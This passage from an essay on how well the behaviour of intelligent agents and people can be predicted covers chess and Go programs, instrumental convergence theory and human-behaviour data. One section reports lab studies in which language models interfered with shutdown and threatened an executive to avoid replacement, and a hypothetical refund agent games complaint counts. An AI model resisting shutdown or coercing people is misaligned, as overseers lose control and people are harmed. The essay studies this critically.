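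The network also played worse than Stockfish where its predictions fell short of Stockfish's estimates. In a tournament between programs, it earned a rating of 2299, against 2711 for the version of Stockfish that supplied the estimates. In smaller experiments, a network trained directly on Stockfish's moves chose the same move as Stockfish in about 57 per cent of test positions and solved about 66 per cent of a set of chess puzzles. A network trained on Stockfish's estimates matched 63 per cent of the moves and solved 83 per cent of the puzzles.

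Small errors mattered most in positions that were already won. Several moves might have an estimated winning chance close to 100 per cent, so the network would switch from one winning plan to another between moves and sometimes draw. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose the move in such positions. Someone who predicts an expert's judgement of each move almost perfectly may still fail to get the expert's result.

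### Time, copies and known weaknesses

A reader of Arbital objected that a person could carry out Deep Blue's whole calculation with pencil and paper, and so predict every move. This is correct in principle, but it would take far too long in practice. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. Someone who checked one position a minute, day and night, would need more than 68,000 years to get through those 36 billion positions and predict a single move.

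Extra time also helps in less extreme cases. A novelist can spend a week on a deduction that the detective makes in a second, and can choose the solution before inventing the clues. Vinge doubted that time could make up for every difference in intelligence. He distinguished a mind only faster than ours from one better in kind, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight.

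A person trying to predict an AI is better placed than a dog trying to predict a person. A dog cannot follow written instructions, but a person can carry out the steps of any program without understanding what they achieve. If we had a chess program's code and enough time, we could therefore predict any single move it made, however brilliant. We could not predict a brilliant person this way, because nobody has the equivalent code for a human being.

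Running a copy of the program is a much quicker way to get the same answer. If Anna runs Deep Blue on a second computer, she can find out what it will play in any position. She can also make those moves in her own games, so the third step is still true, and she now plays as well as Deep Blue. The argument holds only if we count the copy as part of the predictor, who is then no longer less capable than the program. Developers can normally run copies of their own systems in the same way, but a copy shows only what the system will do in the situations someone gives it.

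Knowing a weakness is a different kind of advantage, because it lets a player beat a stronger agent without becoming better at the game overall. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The opponent could run KataGo's neural network on any position to see what it would do, but had no access to the network's weights. Its training took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but still lost to human amateurs.

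The opponent won by luring KataGo into specific blunders. An early version got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. When the researchers blocked this trick, a new version learned to surround a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, which KataGo failed to protect in time. This version won 72 per cent of its games even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. They could predict that KataGo would mishandle one kind of position, even though they couldn't have predicted most of its moves.

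The opponent also won more often when it predicted KataGo more accurately. It could plan its moves using either an approximation of KataGo that left out the search, which took little computation, or a full simulation. Against a KataGo that searched only a little, the early version of the opponent won 15 per cent of its games with the approximation and 88 per cent with the full simulation. The full simulation multiplied the opponent's calculations by the amount of searching KataGo did, so the computation required soon became large.

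A customer of the shop may be in the same position as the human experts. The refund agent may have far more information than he does about consumer law and the shop's terms, but he only needs to have discovered that it never questions a claim about a birthday present.

### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what it means for a weak chess player to believe that Kasparov is better than another grandmaster. The weak player would guess the same next move for either of them, the best one he can see. His belief affects only how he expects the game to end, which is with Kasparov winning. Yudkowsky compared this with being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city, where the passenger can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns.

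Chess ratings express such forecasts in numbers. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised, gives each player a rating based on past results. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is *D* points above the other's, that player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

For an advantage of 400 points, this gives 1/(1 + 10<sup>−1</sup>) = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The stronger player should score about 91 points in 100 games. A forecaster can predict this without foreseeing any moves or even knowing the rules of chess. With an advantage of 800 points, the expected score rises to 0.99. As the gap widens, the result becomes more certain, even though the weaker player becomes less able to predict the stronger one's moves.

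The formula predicts an average score, which is closer to predicting a rate than to predicting the result of one game. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish was rated 3652 in April 2026 and Leela Chess Zero, another strong program, was rated 3444. The difference of 208 points gives Stockfish an expected score of about 0.77. If Stockfish achieved this by winning 54 games in 100 and drawing the rest, someone who predicted a Stockfish win in every game would be wrong 46 times.

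Elo's formula also assumes that playing strength is a single quantity. The opponent that Wang and colleagues trained beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong human players, and human amateurs beat the opponent. No three ratings can represent this cycle, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats. A forecast based on the opponent's games against people would have given it almost no chance against KataGo. Predictions based on general strength are therefore least reliable when somebody has looked for a specific weakness.

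### Why the result does not follow from the moves

A forecast of a chess game's result is more than a summary of forecasts about the moves, as a thought experiment on Arbital shows. On each turn, you give a probability for every move that Deep Blue might make. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue.

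If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, its search has probably found something you missed, so you should become more pessimistic about your chances of winning. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably blundered by chance. A forecaster with unlimited computing power could work out where every sequence of moves leads, and would not need to be told which program was which. The rest of us need to know that Deep Blue chooses its moves because they help it to win.

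Readers of Yudkowsky's essay disagreed about whether there is anything special about this kind of prediction. One reader, in the discussion thread *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, pointed out that anyone can predict that many tosses of a fair coin will come out about half heads, even though nobody can predict a single toss. In 10,000 tosses, the number of heads will be between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95 per cent of the time. But this result follows from the forecasts for the individual tosses, since they are independent and each has a probability of one half, and no other property of the coin affects it.

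Another reader of *Belief in Intelligence* gave the example of a thermostat. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room for weeks ahead, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. This seems to be a better objection, because it shows that a system can have predictable results and unpredictable actions without being intelligent, as long as it corrects for whatever pushes it off course. Intelligence extends the range of disturbances that a system can correct for. A person can close an open window, for example, which a thermostat cannot do.

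### What the forecaster has to know about the aim

The passenger's forecast depends on the driver wanting to reach the airport, being competent to plan a route, and knowing the city well enough to follow it. If the driver secretly wants the passenger to stay another day, better driving and local knowledge won't make arrival any more likely.

This condition is easy to miss in Elo ratings because they come from games that both players tried to win. Suppose a chess teacher rated 2400 plays a child rated 1000. The formula gives the teacher an expected score of more than 0.999. If the teacher loses on purpose to encourage the child, the forecast is wrong, even though the teacher's ability hasn't changed. Someone who knew the teacher's aim could have predicted the child's victory just as confidently.

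Greater capability thus makes the outcome more predictable only for someone who knows the agent's aim. Suppose the shop replaces its refund agent with a much more capable model and tells it to reduce the number of open complaints. The number will fall whether the agent tries to satisfy customers or only to close cases, perhaps by asking for more photographs until customers give up. An agent's conduct often fits more than one aim, so the shop may not know whether to expect satisfied customers or customers who have given up.

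Chess programs are an easy case because their programmers chose the aim and the program can affect only the board. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice cannot imagine every move a strong program might make, but knows that it won't knock over the board. A forecaster cannot assume, without checking, that an agent with access to a company's email and bank account is limited in these ways.

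Critics of Vinge have proposed other ways to predict a future shaped by superintelligence, and Yampolskiy quotes two of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence could arrange the world to suit its values, so we should predict the world by asking what values the system's makers are likely to have. The physicist Michael Nielsen thought that we could at least exclude some futures, because even a superintelligence must obey the laws of physics. Nielsen's method doesn't require knowing the agent's aim, but it excludes only what is physically impossible. We could predict much more with Bostrom's method, provided that the makers succeed in giving the system the values they intend.

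### Subgoals that suit almost any aim

Some theorists think we can forecast part of an agent's conduct even if we don't know its aim. Travellers set out for many different places, but nearly all of them need money. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. We might infer that the cables carry electricity efficiently, and that someone intelligent designed them, without knowing what the electricity was for.

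The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied this reasoning to AI in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, improve themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals unchanged, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. His example was a robot whose only aim is to play good chess. It cannot play if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to resist even without a fear of death or an instinct for survival.

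Bostrom stated the idea in its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that certain subgoals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list of subgoals is close to Omohundro's. He combined this thesis with a second, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both are true, we can infer a good deal about an agent's subgoals from its intelligence, but little about its final goal.

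This is a forecast by reasoning alone, at least in the looser sense of "a priori", since neither author had observed any of the agents in question. It describes a tendency that agents will have, but not which acts will result, how often they will occur or how strong the tendency will be, so it is neither an action prediction nor a rate prediction. Omohundro's exception for designers who take precautions also makes it hard to refute. If a system lets someone switch it off, a defender of the thesis can reply that the system is not advanced enough, or that its training counteracted the tendency.

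### A theorem and its assumptions

Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, put part of the argument into mathematical form. For example, suppose an agent can let itself be switched off, which leads to one final situation, or stay on and choose between three others. The four situations have different values for the agent, but we don't know which value belongs to which situation. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the values. Being switched off has the highest value in six of them, and staying on is best in the other 18.

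The theorem covers many larger problems with the same kind of symmetry. Roughly, suppose that one choice leads to a set of long-run possibilities that contains a copy of everything another choice leads to. Then for any list of rewards, at least half of the ways to distribute them among the situations make the first choice at least as good as the second. Turner and colleagues define the power available in a situation as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there. Keeping more possibilities open generally means having more power. The result relies on these assumptions:

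- There are finitely many situations, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent acts optimally, so it never makes a mistake in pursuing its rewards.
- For the results about long-run possibilities, the agent is patient and cares about distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones.
- "Most" reward functions means most of the ways to rearrange the rewards, whether or not any developer would ever produce them.

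The last assumption is the most doubtful as a basis for prediction. Developers do not choose an AI system's aims at random, and if they succeed in training a system to accept being switched off, it doesn't matter that most other aims would lead it to resist. The answer also depends on how we describe the problem. The small example counts being switched off as one outcome. If the agent cares about what happens in the world afterwards, and there are three ways that could go, then being switched off and staying on each lead to three possible outcomes, and the advantage of staying on disappears.

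Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the second assumption in a later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), which covers many agents that do not act optimally. The result depends instead on whether changing an agent's settings could redirect it to different outcomes. This brings the theorem closer to real systems, but it is still based on counting possible settings and does not show which of them training is likely to produce. Turner has since warned against treating the original theorem as a forecast about trained systems.

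### Gallow's criticism and the replies

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine Bostrom's thesis. He imagined a superintelligent agent whose basic desires were picked at random, and asked which choices it would be more likely to make. He found that the agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later. He found no general bias towards the rest of Bostrom's list, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. Gallow concluded that the biases he found give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

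Gallow's result is easier to understand given that random desires could include a desire to be switched off, or to have fewer resources, just as readily as the opposite. When Omohundro and Bostrom spoke of "almost any" aim, they seem to have meant aims that somebody might actually give a machine, such as winning at chess or making paper clips, and an agent usually does have to keep running to achieve those. This defence is reasonable, but it weakens the claim to have reasoned without knowing the agent's aim, because it relies on experience of which aims people build into machines.

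In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney argued that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most aims, but that it may not help us much in predicting what an agent will do. We often can't say which of two options gives more power unless we know what the agent wants. For example, a fishing boat gives more power than a printing press to someone who wants fish, but not to someone who wants readers. Tarsney thought that the claim is more predictive for an agent with a real chance of near-absolute power, since that would serve almost any aim. If so, the claim is least useful for predicting the behaviour of the agents that we can test safely.

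### Testing the forecast in the laboratory

When Omohundro and Bostrom made their forecast, there was no system to test it on. By 2025, researchers could put language models into situations where being shut down or replaced would stop them from finishing a task.

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), from Palisade Research, reports one such series of tests. The researchers gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. In an early round, OpenAI's model o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been told to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it had. In the full study of thirteen models, some interfered in as many as 97 per cent of runs under some wordings despite an explicit instruction not to, while others hardly ever did. The rates changed with the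 strength of the instruction and its position in the prompt.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind disputed what the early results meant in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They observed that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told the models plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they examined stopped interfering. They concluded that confusion about what the user wanted explained the behaviour better than a drive for self-preservation. Palisade's later tests used clearer instructions, and some models still interfered.

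The two sides may disagree more about self-preservation than about Omohundro's forecast. His chess robot resists shutdown only because its goal is to play chess, so a model that resists to finish some mathematics is behaving as he predicted. But he also expected resistance to be hard to avoid, and the fact that a sentence stops it in several models counts against that, at least for this generation of systems.

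In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested sixteen models from several developers in a more elaborate situation, set in an invented company. The material available to each model showed that it would soon be replaced and included private information that it could use to threaten the person responsible. When the company's goals also conflicted with the goal the model had been given, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made a threat in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. When there was neither a planned replacement nor a goal conflict, threats almost disappeared. Instructions not to behave this way made threats less common but did not eliminate them.

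The comparison between conditions is the strongest evidence here for convergent subgoals, because the models behaved much worse when they had something to lose. The rates are harder to interpret. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that they had designed the situation to leave the model few other ways to protect its goal, and had placed the damaging information where it would stand out. Claude Opus 4 made threats in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was a test. This might mean that the model behaves worse when it believes the consequences are real, but the runs may also have differed in other ways, since the researchers did not control what the model believed.

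Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, criticised this line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. They asked for clearer hypotheses and more careful use of words such as "scheming". The criticism applies less to the Anthropic and Palisade experiments, which varied their conditions and counted the results, though neither could establish why a model acted as it did.

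Another possible explanation is that the models were trained on many stories in which a computer refuses to be switched off, and may continue such a story when a test resembles one. Instrumental reasoning would produce the same behaviour in these tests, but the two explanations predict different behaviour in situations unlike any story. There, an agent that reasons about its task should still resist if being shut down would prevent it from finishing, whereas a model that only imitates stories should resist mainly when the situation resembles one, even if it has no unfinished task.

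## Experiments and records on how predictable people are

Today's language models have existed for only a few years, but governments have kept detailed records of human behaviour for two centuries, and psychologists have run thousands of experiments. These sources show how well anyone has predicted what people do. Each result has to be compared with a baseline, which is how well a forecaster could do knowing almost nothing about the person.

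### Steady rates of crime and marriage

In the 1820s the French government began to publish yearly figures from its criminal courts. The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet analysed them in *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages* (1831; English translation 1984). These are his figures for the assize courts, which tried serious crimes:

| Year | People accused | People convicted | Convictions per 100 accused |
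|---|---|---|---|
| 1826 | 6,988 | 4,348 | 62 |
| 1827 | 6,929 | 4,236 | 61 |
| 1828 | 7,396 | 4,551 | 61 |
| 1829 | 7,373 | 4,475 | 61 |

Quetelet predicted that in 1830 the French courts would again try about one inhabitant in 4,463 and convict 61 of every 100 people tried. If the figures differed although France seemed unchanged, he would conclude that some cause had changed without his noticing. France had a revolution that July, which could also have explained a difference, so no result could have refuted his principle that the same causes produce the same effects.

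By 1835 Quetelet was more confident. He wrote that we can predict how many people will become murderers, forgers and poisoners, almost as we can predict births and deaths. The University of St Andrews' *Adolphe Quetelet on crime* reproduces the passage.

The English historian Henry Thomas Buckle made such figures famous in 1857. He reported that people in London and Paris forgot to address about the same proportion of their letters every year. Marriages in England rose and fell with wages and the price of food, and Buckle inferred that they were unconnected to personal feelings. Between 1846 and 1850, London had between 213 and 266 suicides a year. He concluded that in a given state of society a certain number of people must kill themselves, and that neither love of life nor fear of the afterlife could prevent it.

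The figures do not support that "must". Suppose that each of France's 32 million inhabitants independently had one chance in 4,463 of being accused in a given year. The total would average about 7,170, and chance would typically move it by about √7,170, or 85, in either direction. The total can therefore stay steady without any law forcing people to act, as long as the population is large and people's chances stay much the same. The real totals differed from the average by between 183 and 242, so they were less regular than this simple model. Reviewing Quetelet, the *Athenaeum* compared the two kinds of cause with those in a game of dice. The shape of the die is the same at every throw and determines how often each face comes up in the long run, while the gambler's hand varies and helps determine each single throw.

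Buckle's inference about marriage fails for another reason. A couple who put off their wedding because bread was expensive still had feelings about each other. They also took the price of bread into account, as many other couples did that year.

The rates also did not help anyone predict an individual's act. A forecaster who predicted for each person in France that they would not be accused that year would have been right 4,462 times out of 4,463, but wrong about everyone who was accused. Quetelet recognised that a man with a propensity to steal might not commit a single theft while he was observed, so he compared age groups instead. He estimated that men aged 21 to 25 and men aged 35 to 40 had propensities to theft in the ratio five to three.

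The tables cannot settle the dispute about free will either, because both sides would expect steady totals. Buckle believed that complete knowledge of a person's motives and circumstances would allow certain prediction, whereas F. W. J. Schelling expected laws to hold overall but not in every particular case. Quetelet thought that better institutions could lower the rates, since they depended on social conditions. This dependence also means that a forecast from past rates is good only while those conditions last.

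### Traits and single acts

Psychologists hoped to predict individuals' behaviour by measuring their traits. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in the classroom, at games and at home. The correlation between one test and another averaged only about 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It should have been much higher if honesty were a fixed trait, because the same children would have cheated in each test.

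Walter Mischel reviewed this and much later research in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) and found that personality questionnaires seldom correlated above about 0.3 with what people did in a particular situation. If half of a group scored high on a test of honesty, and half of the group returned a wallet they found, a correlation of 0.3 would mean that 65 per cent of the high scorers returned it, compared with 35 per cent of the low scorers. Someone who relied on the test would predict correctly 65 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

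Seymour Epstein replied in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) that Mischel's critics and supporters had both been looking at too few acts. He had people record their feelings and behaviour day after day, and found that one day was a poor guide to another, but that averages over many days agreed closely. An old formula from the theory of mental tests explains why. If single acts have a correlation of *r* with each other, then the correlation between one average of *k* acts and another is

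$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If single acts correlate at 0.23, Hartshorne and May's figure, then averages of 14 acts correlate with each other at 0.81. Averaging tends to cancel out whatever is peculiar to each occasion, leaving what the person brings to all of them.

In the same model, a long record helps little in predicting the next act. However long the record is, the correlation between a person's past average and a single new act cannot exceed √*r*, which is 0.48 when *r* = 0.23. A teacher with an endless record of a child's honesty could predict very accurately how often the child would cheat over a year, but would still often be wrong about whether the child would cheat on a particular spelling test. Mischel was therefore right about predicting single acts, and Epstein was right about predicting averages over many acts.

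A forecaster can get past this ceiling by learning how the person responds to particular situations. Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright (1994) observed children at a summer camp for an average of 167 hours each. They recorded, for example, how aggressive a child was after another child's teasing and after an adult's warning. Two children with the same average level of aggression could differ consistently, one reacting mainly to teasing and the other mainly to warnings. Character matters little in some situations. Daring and cautious drivers both stop at a red light, so a forecaster can predict that a driver will stop without knowing which kind is driving.

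### Predicting how a life will go

The most thorough attempt to forecast individual lives was the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). It used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers over many years, tested the children and visited their homes. Contestants received 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families, covering the time from the child's birth to age nine.

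The contestants had to predict six facts about each family when the child was 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit", the family's material hardship, whether it had suffered an eviction, whether the child's main carer had lost a job through a layoff, and whether that carer had taken part in job training. They received the answers for half of the families, so that their programs could learn from them, and the organisers kept the rest for scoring. The score was

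$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where *y<sub>i</sub>* is the true outcome for family *i*, *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is the prediction, and *ȳ* is the average among the families whose answers the teams had seen. Perfect predictions score 1. Predicting the average for everybody scores 0.

The best of 160 teams scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model did almost as well, and better than many of the teams, using four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measurement of the outcome or a close proxy.

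For eviction, an *R*² of 0.05 is only slightly better than giving every family the same chance. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, which reanalyses the contest, reports that 6 per cent of the training families had been evicted. If the families being predicted were evicted at the same rate, a forecaster who gave each a 6 per cent chance would have an average Brier score of 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.056. An *R*² of 0.05 improves this only to about 0.054. For eviction, layoff and job training, the errors were small for families in which the event did not happen and large for those in which it did.

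The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than the best of them was to the actual outcomes, so the errors probably came mainly from what the data contained. In an account by Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020), Sara McLanahan, a sociologist who helped organise the contest, suggested that either luck plays a major part in people's lives or social scientists' theories leave out important variables.

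Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to find out more. They divide the average squared error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \hat f(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(X) - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X])^2\big]$$

*X* stands for everything the researchers measured about a child, *Y* for the child's later grades and *f̂* for the prediction method. The first part, which they call irreducible error, is the variation in grades among children who look identical in the data. The second, learning error, is the difference between the prediction and the true average for such children. A better method or a larger sample reduces only learning error.

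The interviews gave examples of the first. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but after the last measurements her father died, her mother became depressed and Bella began to fail at school. The best program had predicted an average grade of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy they call Charles, who reported 1.75. That term he was attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother made him come back upstairs, and his grades recovered. Another girl, Lola, had an average of 3.75, against a forecast of 3.04. When her mother was in trouble, an elderly neighbour had got Lola ready for school every morning, and no survey question covered that.

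These explanations came after the event, and people can usually find a story to fit a grade they already know. Lundberg and colleagues did not tell each family's main interviewer the predicted or actual grade, which guards against leading questions but not against hindsight in the family. The explanations also don't show how much each part contributes to the error. Even if all 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be 2<sup>12,942</sup> possible combinations, so hardly any two children in the data are identical. Error is "irreducible" only relative to the data. Someone who learned of the father's death could have revised Bella's forecast, so these cases do not establish a limit in principle.

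Some outcomes, such as how long a person lives, are even harder to predict. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best of several machine-learning methods predicted individual lifespans from basic social and demographic facts with an *R*² of 0.013. Most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82 years, so it mostly failed to distinguish people who died early from those who reached old age. Life insurers can still make money because they only need to predict average lifespans.

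Richer data may help in some cases. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models could use texts written by 11-year-olds to predict cognitive ability and later education about as well as, or better than, teachers' assessments or genetic data. But neither of those had been very accurate about individuals. How far someone goes in education may also be easier to predict than an eviction, because it results from many years of schoolwork, while an eviction can follow from one bad month.

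### Where someone will be in the next hour

Daily movement looks far more predictable. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) studied three months of records from 50,000 mobile phone users. The records gave the nearest phone mast each time a user made or received a call or message, and the researchers reconstructed each person's hourly location from them.

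They first estimated each person's entropy, *S*, a measure of how uncertain the next location is, given the whole history of earlier ones. Its typical value was 0.8 bits, about as much uncertainty as a random choice among 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or 1.7, places. An inequality from information theory then limits Π, the share of hours in which any method could name the right place. For a person who visits *N* places, the highest possible Π satisfies

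$$S = -\Pi \log_2 \Pi - (1-\Pi)\log_2(1-\Pi) + (1-\Pi)\log_2(N-1)$$

With *S* = 0.8 and *N* = 64, Π is about 0.93. Song and colleagues found a limit close to 93 per cent for most people, including those who travelled long distances, and hardly anyone had a limit below 80 per cent.

This figure is an upper limit, and they did not build a method that reached it. Simply guessing the place where a person most often is at that hour of the week would be right about 70 per cent of the time. Much of the remaining predictability comes from people staying put. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2017) used more precise GPS data from 604 people in Copenhagen and asked where each person would go next, instead of where they would be in the next short interval. The upper limit fell to about 71 per cent. Correctly predicting that someone will be in bed for most of the night does not help a forecaster predict where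 she will go on Saturday.

### Forecasting a choice from the brain

For *Unconscious Determinants of Free Decisions in the Human Brain* (2008), Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues scanned the brains of fourteen people as they pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. Participants reported when they had made up their minds by noting which letter was on a screen at that moment. A program trained on the scans could tell which button a person would press from signals recorded up to seven seconds before the reported decision. Because the scanner's signal lags behind brain activity by a few seconds, the activity itself occurred even earlier.

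The early forecasts were right about 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. That lowers the average Brier score only from 0.25 to 0.24. Even this small advantage may not show that the brain had begun to decide. People are bad at choosing randomly, and Lages and Jaworska (2012) found that in similar tasks people's previous choices predicted the next one about as well. The scans might have picked up a bias left over from the last few presses. Nothing depended on which button people chose, so the result can't easily be extended to decisions such as whether to marry or change jobs.

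In *The Point of No Return in Vetoing Self-Initiated Movements* (2016), Matthias Schultze-Kraft, Haynes and other researchers in Berlin asked people to press a pedal whenever they chose while a green light was on. Electrodes on the scalp picked up the readiness potential, a slow electrical change that usually comes before a voluntary movement. When a computer detected it, the light turned red to show people that a press had been predicted. Anyone who pressed the pedal after that lost points.

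People could still cancel the movement if the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before it began. If the light came later, they started to move but sometimes stopped before the pedal was fully down. In cancelling, they acted like Scriven's contrary chooser on a very short timescale. But when the light turned red and the person didn't move, the computer may have detected a real intention that the person then gave up, or it may have raised a false alarm.

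### Models trained on people's choices

More recently, researchers have trained language models to predict people's behaviour. In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues built a model called Centaur by further training a version of Meta's Llama on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They left some participants out of the training data and had Centaur predict each of their choices from the instructions and everything that person had done so far.

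Centaur beat the models psychologists had designed for particular tasks in almost every experiment. Its average penalty was 0.44, against 0.56 for those models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the person's actual choice. A penalty of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of *e*<sup>−0.44</sup>, or 64 per cent, and one of 0.56 to 57 per cent, so Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models but still often gave the actual choice a low probability.

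Critics have questioned what Centaur learned. Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) replaced the instructions of some experiments with an order to give one particular answer every time. A model that interpreted the instructions correctly should have given that answer, but Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices. It may rely on patterns in the sequence of earlier choices, which help while the task stays the same. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder and colleagues (2025) made small wording changes that altered the meaning of moral scenarios. People's judgements shifted much more than the responses of the models tested, including Centaur. The accuracy Binz and colleagues measured still stands, but both studies give reasons not to expect it in unfamiliar situations.

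For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model, which answered questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. On a large social survey, the simulations matched 69 per cent of people's answers, while the participants matched 81 per cent of their own earlier answers. Park and colleagues therefore reported a relative accuracy of 85 per cent (69/81). Simulations given only age, sex, race and political views reached about 71 per cent on the same relative scale, so the interviews helped, but much of the accuracy came from knowing what sort of person was answering. The simulations did less well in economic games, where participants made choices about money.

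A larger test was less successful. Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions, and compared them with the real people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a twin's answer and the real person's averaged about 0.2, close to what Hartshorne and May had found for honesty a century earlier.

Group averages are easier for these models to predict than individual behaviour, as they were for Quetelet. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 forecast the results of 70 survey experiments, in which researchers had shown different messages to different groups and compared the average responses. The correlation between forecast and actual effects was 0.85. A campaign could use such a model to choose between two leaflets without knowing which would persuade a particular person.

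### Habits and turning points

People are most predictable on average and in their habits, and least predictable in rare events that change their lives. Some of this contrast comes from the questions researchers asked. Song and colleagues asked how well months of continuous records could predict the next hour, while the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge had to predict six years ahead from a few rounds of interviews. A fair comparison would use the same interval for both, since even a daily commute may change completely over six years.

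Part of the contrast is real, though, because people do some things far more often than others. Someone who goes to work 200 times a year gives a forecaster 200 chances to learn the habit and correct mistakes. But she may leave a job three times in her life, each time for a different reason. Her own record then contains almost nothing to average, so the forecaster has to rely on the rate among people like her.

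The poor forecasts are not evidence of free will. Whether a family faces eviction depends heavily on the landlord, and whether a carer loses her job depends on the employer. Taking part in job training is closer to a personal choice, and the teams predicted that badly too. Robert Kane would expect this if carers were torn over whether to enrol, but so would someone who thought the survey had left out the relevant causes.

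Acts with serious consequences can also be easy to predict when the situation leaves people little choice. Hume's prisoner could be sure that his guards would do their duty at the scaffold without knowing them as individuals.

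## Tests of AI systems and what a result allows one to predict

Quetelet based his forecast on several years of court records. A new AI model has no comparable record because nobody has used it yet, so its developer has to create one by testing. Testers put the model in situations they have chosen, count how often it does a certain thing, and use the count to predict what it will do for customers.

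### From a scenario to a rate

Suppose the shop wants to know how often its refund agent will refund more than 500 euros without a manager's approval. It could find out as follows:

1. The testers decide what counts as a violation. They have to settle, for example, whether two payments of 450 euros for one coffee machine count.
2. They write scenarios, each with a customer's messages, an order history, the agent's instructions and an imitation of the payment system.
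3. They run each scenario several times, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and may pay on one run and refuse on the next.
4. Someone reads the transcripts and marks the violations. If there are thousands of transcripts, another language model usually does this, and people check a sample of its marks.
5. The testers divide the number of violations by the number of runs.

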